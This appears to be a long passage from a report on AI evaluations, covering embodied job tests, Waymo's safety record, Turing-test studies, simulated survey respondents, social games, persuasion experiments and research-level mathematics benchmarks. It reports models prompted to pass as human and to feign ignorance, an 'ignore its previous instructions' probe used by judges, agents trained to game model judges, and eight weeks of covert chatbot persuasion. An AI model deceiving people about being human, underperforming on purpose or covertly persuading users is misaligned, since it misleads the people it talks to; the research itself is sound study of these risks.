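新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) gives results for nine models on 16 jobs. In one version, a model controls two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, the model controls a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base, and must work within its joints' limited range of motion. None of the nine models completed any jobs in this version.

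Each model made only one attempt per job, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain. The difference between the two versions is much more informative. Both used the same orders, so Fable 5.2's failures with the robot can't all come from misunderstanding the job. It was also slow without a body, averaging about five hours per job.

The developers also split the jobs into 80 smaller tasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of these but only two full jobs. In a full job, each step starts from the result of the last one, so loosely pressed coffee can spoil the drink several steps later. Having more steps also makes a job harder to finish, as it did for the simulated chores. If a job had five steps and Opus 5.5 had a 49% chance of completing each, it would finish about 3% of the jobs, or less than one in 16, so completing two is no worse than expected from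 its results on the smaller tasks.

The developers used three short tasks (pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag) to test whether success in their simulator carries over to real life. GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program for each task and corrected it in simulation. The developers then ran the same programs on a matching physical robot, which succeeded in 85.6% of attempts. On each task the success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

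This gap is much smaller than one might expect from the plug trials, but the conditions were also much easier. The programs were finished before the physical trials began, and the developers had matched the simulated and real cameras, grippers and room dimensions. The check therefore supports the simulator's treatment of water, wiping and soft bags, but it doesn't show that a robot able to make a latte in simulation could make one in a café, because small differences would build up over the whole job.

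### Waymo's record in service

Even hundreds of successful attempts provide little information about rare accidents. Applied to accidents, the Wilson formula shows that a robot would need about 3,800 attempts without one before the upper limit on its accident rate fell to one in a thousand. Ember-0's six stations would take eight days to run that many. At that rate, a home robot doing ten jobs a day would still have an accident every hundred days on average.

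Driverless cars have driven far enough to measure how often they are involved in injury crashes. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The household robot tests provide far less evidence about harm.

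Waymo's driving record took a long time to build up. Holson told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The record also has weaknesses that a controlled trial avoids. Waymo did the analysis itself, the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, and some of the miles were driven with software versions no longer in use.

An average over millions of miles can also hide a serious weakness in one situation. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says the freeway incidents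 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added any crashes to its injury figures. A trial could have exposed the fault, but only if its designers had thought to include a staged road closure.

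## Turing tests with human judges

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is human. In some versions, the judge exchanges messages with only one of them and says whether it is human. The judge's opinion decides the score, since there is no answer key or list of goal conditions. The idea dates from 1950, but no machine met a common standard for passing in a controlled experiment until 2024.

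### What Turing proposed

In *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them written questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

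Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Some organisers turned this forecast into a pass mark, under which a machine had to fool 30% of the judges. In 2014 the University of Reading announced on this basis that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

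In 1952 Turing described a simpler version in which a jury questions a single contestant. This two-party test is easier to run but harder to interpret. Suppose judges can't tell people from machines at all, but are suspicious and answer "machine" 70% of the time. Machines and real people will then each be judged human in 30% of their games. A machine's score therefore means little without the score of real people under the same conditions.

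In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and must decide which is human. A suspicious judge can't lower both scores, because the person loses every game the machine wins. Random guessing would give the machine a 50% win rate, which is also the rate at which it does as well as the person.

### Judges with one witness

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with the two-party test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried different prompts in a public online game. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

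Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled experiment for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some acted as human witnesses. The rest were judges, and each had one five-minute conversation with a human witness, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Both GPT models had instructions to behave like a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

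In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4 because judges did no better than chance at identifying it, even though they usually spotted ELIZA. But the judges accepted real people significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart slightly. In an equal mix of conversations with people and with GPT-4, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, the average of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4.

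The published version of the study, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a test on undergraduates. Judges took GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model given the same prompt, to be human in 77% of games, and took real people to be human in 71%.

### Judges with two witnesses

Three-party experiments followed in 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gave the full results in a journal in May 2026. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw the conversations with the human and the machine side by side and had up to five minutes before choosing which was human. The machine replied after a delay based on message length, so its speed wouldn't give it away. A typical round had eight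 messages.

All the language models received basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and facts about the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also received a persona prompt describing an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments by publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

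| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 254 |
| Llama with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 247 |
| Llama without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 125 |

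GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, or 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78%. If judges had been guessing, it would have won about 127, with a standard deviation of 8 games. The result is more than seven standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion experiments. Each judge played this system only once, so a few gullible judges can't have produced the result by playing it repeatedly.

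The results for Llama are less clear. Judges thought it was the human 56% of the time overall, but the rate was clearly above half among Prolific workers and slightly below half among undergraduates. The undergraduates were better judges, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but most of them still judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than another student, to be the human.

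UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, compared with about 21% for the older GPT-4o. Most of that gap comes from the prompt, because only GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 led GPT-4o by 14 points.

### Longer games and other judges

Because five minutes is a short time to question two strangers, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment, with 15-minute games and 205 Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, just enough to be statistically above chance. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

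The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate was nine points lower than in the five-minute games and ELIZA's was almost 11 points lower, though each drop could be chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, which could be due to the model, the time limit or both. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more, which would also be closer to the tests described in some forecasting questions.

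A stricter experiment in New Zealand, reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), produced a very different result. It had no time limit and included Turing's original game, with a man and a woman, as a baseline. Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 baseline games (43%) and the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that the model had clearly failed, and criticised earlier experiments for their five-minute limit.

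The time limit probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The New Zealand games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games in the tests that GPT-5 and Llama later passed. Temtsin and colleagues also found no link between a game's length and the judge's accuracy. But they used an older model and told it to write formally, nearly the opposite of the San Diego persona. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo fails with that prompt, but it is little evidence about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

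None of these experiments specifically recruited experts in AI or psychology as judges. The 2023 study found that judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In the later preregistered experiments, knowledge of language models had no consistent effect. But judges in the five-minute three-party games received no feedback between rounds, so nobody knows how much they could have improved with training.

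Two experiments from 2026 changed who takes part in the test. In one, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language models met in group chats of four and all acted as judges. They didn't know how many people were in each chat, so a 50% pass mark would make no sense. The people and models sometimes mistook a model for a person.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one author's private messages to build a system that imitated that author to friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 games. That result is consistent with guessing, but by the Wilson formula it also fits a true success rate as high as 82%, so the experiment can't show that friends are unable to tell the difference. The rules also helped the system, because they set a topic for each game, such as rescuing a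 baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged questions about shared memories.

### Clues that people miss

A machine can pass a Turing test because its writing is the same as a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using written answers to questions about short stories. They showed judges one answer by a person and one by a model. They also trained a simple statistical program to use features such as length, typing errors and punctuation to tell the answers apart.

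The program was right about 98% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 93% for GPT-5's, so the newer model wrote somewhat more like people but was still easy for the program to detect. Human judges' sensitivity in picking out the human answer, where 0 means guessing, fell sharply from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-5 scored about 2 when judging the same kind of pairs, mostly by noticing that people made more typing errors and the model used denser punctuation.

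The San Diego conversations also contain clues to which participant was the AI. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, gave 557 pairs of those conversations to automatic judges. The original human judges had been right in 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%.

The persona also made the language model judges much less accurate. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% on witnesses without a persona to 59% on those with one, while people's fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the text, was about equally accurate with and without the persona. But it was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, which isn't a language model, while Claude was right in all of them. Some of the automatic judges may have had an advantage because they were newer than the models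 they judged and could have seen similar text in training. Even so, the persona clearly left differences between the machine's writing and a person's, though it made them hard for people to recognise.

### What a pass shows

Turing argued that if people can't tell a person from a machine in conversation, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. One old objection is that the test measures only behaviour. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the philosopher Ned Block's example of an imaginary machine that passes by looking up its replies in a vast table. The article also describes an interpretation on which this objection matters less, because whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people react to it. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, roboticists at Brown University object to testing language alone. They grant that language models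 have passed the test by many measures but deny that the models are truly intelligent.

Jones and Bergen think the Turing test now mainly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that it can at most add to other evidence of intelligence. The judges' questions support this. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style or the flow of the conversation.

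Questions about the weather or human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective for identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about human experiences because their training data contains so much writing on the subject. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may simply have been better judges. Better questions might lower the machines' scores considerably, but using ordinary people as judges makes the results more convincing as a measure of whether such people would notice a machine in a short online chat.

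Expectations of AI also misled some judges. Several chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a machine. Such expectations could also explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each witness with a mental picture of how people behave, and that a machine can fit this picture better than the real person.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human 73% of the time, which is a problem for the claim that it was indistinguishable from a person. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would correctly identify the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person could beat another just as often. That is true of two individuals, but GPT-4.5 beat a whole group of people on average. It usually passed as human, but its conversations differed from people's in a way that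 judges noticed and mistook for a sign of being human.

The role of the prompt is also disputed. Researchers wrote the persona description that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so they may deserve much of the credit. Temtsin and colleagues had already compared the young, slangy persona in the 2024 study to Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the prompt's social engineering explained the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with none would fail by admitting that it is an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. *HAL* (2026) takes a step toward such training by using the San Diego transcripts to identify 32 traits of humanlike conversation.

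Jones and Bergen respond to the charge that the models relied on simple tricks by arguing that a machine has to seem more human than half of its real opponents, which tricks alone can't achieve. This argument is less convincing, because slang and typing errors could be enough to beat people who write carefully if judges pay most attention to style. Giving the human witnesses the same persona would help to settle the question, and they acknowledge that people might then have done as well as GPT-4.5.

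The prompt's effect shows that GPT-4.5 could play a convincing person but did not work out for itself what kind of person to play, even though its basic instructions stated that it was in a Turing test. Bergen draws the same distinction in the university's announcement. The score therefore measures the model and its instructions together, just as a coding test score reflects both the model and its harness.

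### Hiding ability

Unlike on most benchmarks, a wrong answer can help a model in a Turing test, because knowing too much can reveal that it is a machine. Turing expected this in his 1950 paper. In one of its sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. The prompt for GPT-4 in 2024 likewise told it not to be too knowledgeable, especially about mathematics and languages.

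In the three-party games, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for judges to choose it as the human. One judge explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Becoming better at mathematics therefore doesn't help a model pass as human unless it can also predict which problems an ordinary person would get wrong. This helps explain why GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable.

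AI developers rarely report Turing test results when they release a model. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), by CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, the test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. The human time required is probably not the main obstacle. Each game takes two people five minutes, so 254 games take about 42 person-hours, whereas grading one model on GDPval's professional tasks takes some 2,000 hours of expert time.

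Comparing results over time is a bigger problem. The win rate depends on who the judges are, as the gap between undergraduates and Prolific workers shows, and it may change as people get used to chatbots. A developer can't compare this year's model with last year's unless it tests both again with the same kind of judges. That isn't always possible, since GPT-4.5 was already unavailable for the 15-minute replication.

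Developers have little reason to advertise a high score on a Turing test. Customers want an assistant that does arithmetic correctly, and Hager and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act in arguing that people need to know when they are talking to a machine. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models. A model that wins it could help someone run a fraud or a covert persuasion campaign, so the result may be more useful for safety testing than for sales.

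## Predicting, playing with and persuading people

The judges in a Turing test compare a machine with people in general. Other social tests give a model a narrower job, such as answering a survey as a particular person would, winning a negotiation game or changing someone's mind. Researchers can score many of these tests without a judge's impression by comparing the model's answers with the person's real ones, recording the outcome of the game or measuring how much someone gives to charity.

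### Simulating people from interviews

Social scientists would like to try out surveys and policies on simulated people before they pay to test them on real ones. They usually give a language model a short profile of a person, such as their age, race and politics, and have it answer as that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving the model more information about the person helps. An AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for money.

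The researchers gave a model each person's interview, told it to imitate that person and compared its survey answers with the real ones. They have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures below come from those repeated simulations.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by this figure gives its accuracy relative to the person's own consistency.

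| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from a demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

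The first version of the study became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a relative figure, like those in the last column, and that the simulations did not match 85% of people's answers. Relative figures also look high because a program that knows nothing about anyone and always gives the most common answer already gets 75%. The best simulation in the table covers two thirds of the distance from that 75% to people's own consistency.

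A simulation can match a person's earlier answers more often than the person does. Someone who would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten matches their own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always answers yes matches it 90% of the time. A very good simulation could therefore score above 100% when its accuracy is divided by the person's own consistency.

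Most of the gain doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, perhaps because they reveal the values people express but not how they act when money is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21.

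### Simulated people are too alike

A simulation can match individuals fairly well and still misrepresent how much answers vary across the group. On the General Social Survey, the standard deviation of answers from simulations based on profiles was only 70% of that of the real answers. Adding the interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

The simulations also exaggerated the effects of five published psychology experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with profiles and 4.9 with the fullest information. A researcher who used them to plan a real experiment could recruit too few participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect inflated 4.9 times would suggest a sample about 24 times too small.

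Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations of real people, known as digital twins, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they would be to share an article. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for simulations from demographic profiles and 62.9% for random answers. This measure gives credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 is 83% accurate.

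Correlation is more informative here. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Park's team had originally calculated correlations across all of one person's answers. Those can be high even if a simulation uses no information about that person, because nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others.

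The two studies used different models, questions and personal information, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Peng and colleagues suspect that models do better on well-known surveys because they have seen the results in training. Seeing the results could help a model find the most common answer, but not which participants answered differently, so it probably doesn't explain the ten points that the interviews added.

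Both studies found that the simulations behaved too rationally. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that twins made decisions more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory than like people.

### SimBench

Many uses of simulation need only the distribution of a group's answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of group answers into one benchmark. One question describes a train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two. The model has to predict what percentage of a group would divert it.

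SimBench scores a model's prediction of how people will answer a question by how much it improves on guessing an even split. In a simplified example, if 80% of people would choose the first of two answers, a guess of 50% is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 70% is off by only 10 points, which is two thirds less error, so it scores 67 out of 100. A model that predicts 100% is off by 20 points and scores only 33, although it picked the more popular answer. A prediction worse than an even split gets a negative score. The actual formula divides by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people are evenly split on a question.

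Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, scored 40.8 on SimBench, the highest of 45 models, and ten models scored below zero. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, which fits the lack of variety in simulated individuals. Hu and colleagues also found that SimBench scores had a 0.94 correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam benchmark. Models that know more are better at predicting survey answers, although extra knowledge could give them away in a Turing test.

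More recent models can predict ordinary opinion surveys quite accurately. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 saw a few examples and then predicted the answers to new questions, assigning an average of 3.3 percentage points of responses to the wrong options. But on another set of questions in the study, predicting the national result for every group misplaced only 5.6 points, so the errors are small partly because the groups answer similarly.

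SimBench measures resemblance to human answers, with a maximum score of 100. In practice the highest achievable score is slightly lower, because the human answers come from samples and a second sample would give slightly different percentages.

### Centaur and psychology experiments

Centaur is a model that predicts individual choices in psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened before it.

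Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. If p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, the score is the average of −ln p, and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical p of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and the specialised models that psychologists use for particular tasks averaged 0.56 (57%). There is a limit to how good this score can get, but nobody knows exactly what it is. For example, if someone chose between two options completely at random, no model could average better than 0.69.

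Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. It beat a specialised model when a familiar task was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when an experiment had three slot machines instead of two. The journal Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Critics doubted that Centaur understood the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. It still beat the specialised models on all four, and it beat them on two when only the list of past choices was left. People's choices often follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, so a program can predict some of them without knowing the task.

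In another version, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, and Centaur mostly ignored it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript shows a participant who often doesn't choose J, and a good predictor of that person should also ignore the order. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the instructions to some extent.

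Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur never takes part in an experiment and only completes stories about people who do. That is a fair description, and it doesn't make the predictions less useful. But a good score shows only that Centaur's predictions resemble human choices, not whether anything like human thinking produces them.

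### Games and negotiations

In a game with other players, a model has to act on its predictions. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break their promises. In 2022 Meta reported that its program Cicero had ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an anonymous online league. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove one player, and then the werewolves secretly remove another. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

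The rules determine who wins these games, so nobody has to judge how persuasive or perceptive a player was. But a player's win rate depends heavily on its role. Suppose a game starts with a vote among five villagers and two werewolves. If the votes remove players at random, the village wins 23% of the time. A model that wins half its games is therefore doing much better than chance as a villager but much worse than chance as a werewolf.

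Win rates measure skill against particular opponents. A model can win every game against weak players but will win fewer against stronger ones, so the test has no fixed ceiling.

In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), two agents play characters with private goals in scenarios such as negotiations. For example, one character might want at least $200 for a bicycle while the other wants to pay no more than $150. A judge, either a person or GPT-4, reads the conversation and rates each agent on seven scales, including how far it achieved its goal, how believable it was, whether it kept its secrets and how the relationship changed.

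Goal completion is scored from 0 to 10, and following social rules from −10 to 0. The overall score is the average of all seven scores, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) puts its maximum at about 6.4. The highest achievable score is lower in scenarios like the bicycle sale, because the two characters can't both fully achieve their goals.

Agents that do well in one conversation may not do well over many. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tested agents over long series of conversations. Those with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the series went on, while people remained good at it.

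### Models as judges and partners

A model judge is cheap and can rate thousands of conversations, but a developer can also train an agent to get high ratings from it. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained agents using GPT-4's ratings and also collected ratings from people, which showed that GPT-4 overestimated the agents trained for social interaction. When an agent is trained on a judge's ratings, a higher score may come from real improvement or from learning what that judge rates highly, and only a separate judge can tell the two apart.

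Model judges also favour their own model. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle emotional conversations, with either a Qwen or a DeepSeek model playing the other person. Each gave its own model a higher score than the other did. Without those scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlation with human judges' rankings was lower, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.70 for DeepSeek, so checking one model against another can't replace a check against people. The human judges seemed to pay more attention to how a model positioned itself in the conversation.

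Using a model to play the other person also changes what the test requires. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the behaviour of real users with that of 31 models acting as users of the same agent on 165 tasks. Even the four models trained to behave like people or simulate users still behaved differently from real users. An agent may therefore score well with simulated users and still have trouble with real ones.

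### Changing people's minds

Persuasion experiments avoid this problem by measuring changes in real people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected almost 19,000 conversations in four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The effect is the difference from a control group that had discussed a neutral topic with ChatGPT.

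The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
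| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI's lead came largely from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' pace and length, it was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it for hours, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

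These experiments therefore measure persuasive effect rather than skill at arguing. With the same number of words, the AI may be no better than a good debater. But a campaign that uses AI to send messages has no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted result is more relevant to what the campaign could achieve. That result doesn't apply to spoken debates, because nobody can speak 294 words in a second.

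An effect score has no clear human ceiling, although the agreement scale stops at 100. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already agreed with a policy, possibly because their agreement had less room to rise. Researchers can also use this method to compare models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models with 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

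### Donations and lasting effects

People might agree with a chatbot in a survey without changing what they do, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

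In another experiment with real money, described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much they chose to give. The amounts were larger than in the Claude experiment, and the conversations were meant to give advice, whereas Claude was instructed to raise donations. An AI's effect on giving therefore seems to depend on its instructions and the amount of money involved.

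The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

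### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

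Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The gap was smaller on the study's attitude scale but still about tenfold, at 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The result doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, because the open conversation was very persuasive. Exposure probably explains most of the difference. A chatbot that waits for one economic policy to come up may get few chances to argue about it, while an open conversation is entirely about that policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. The 21 points may also fade. If they faded as much as the AI's effect did in the earlier experiments, about three would remain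 after several months.

The study tested only one policy and a chatbot that didn't raise the subject itself. A more insistent chatbot might change more minds, or might annoy people so much that they leave. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, its effects should already be visible, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Tadepalli found no evidence of such effects. Small effects would be hard to detect in an election, though, because researchers can't compare it with the same election without chatbots.

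## Unsolved problems in mathematics

A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, so test builders can set open problems, which no one has solved yet, and still grade the answers strictly. A model is much less likely to have memorised the answer to an open problem than to an exam question, and a correct answer is also a new discovery.

### From the Olympiad to research questions

In mid-2024 AI systems still had trouble with high-school mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Olympiad answers are full written proofs, so a program can't grade them against a simple answer key. The official judges who marked AI solutions used a grading practice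 that the Olympiad had refined over decades. Epoch AI observes that the grading went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was for a benchmark. But the problems had known solutions, so the judges knew what a correct proof could look like.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains unpublished problems up to research level. The problem writers know the answers, and a program grades the models' responses. Every model in the first round of tests scored below 2%, according to the blog downes.ca. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in Tier 4, the hardest part, in October 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 (31%), including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models' results on the other 20 are better evidence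 of their ability.

### Testing a proposed object

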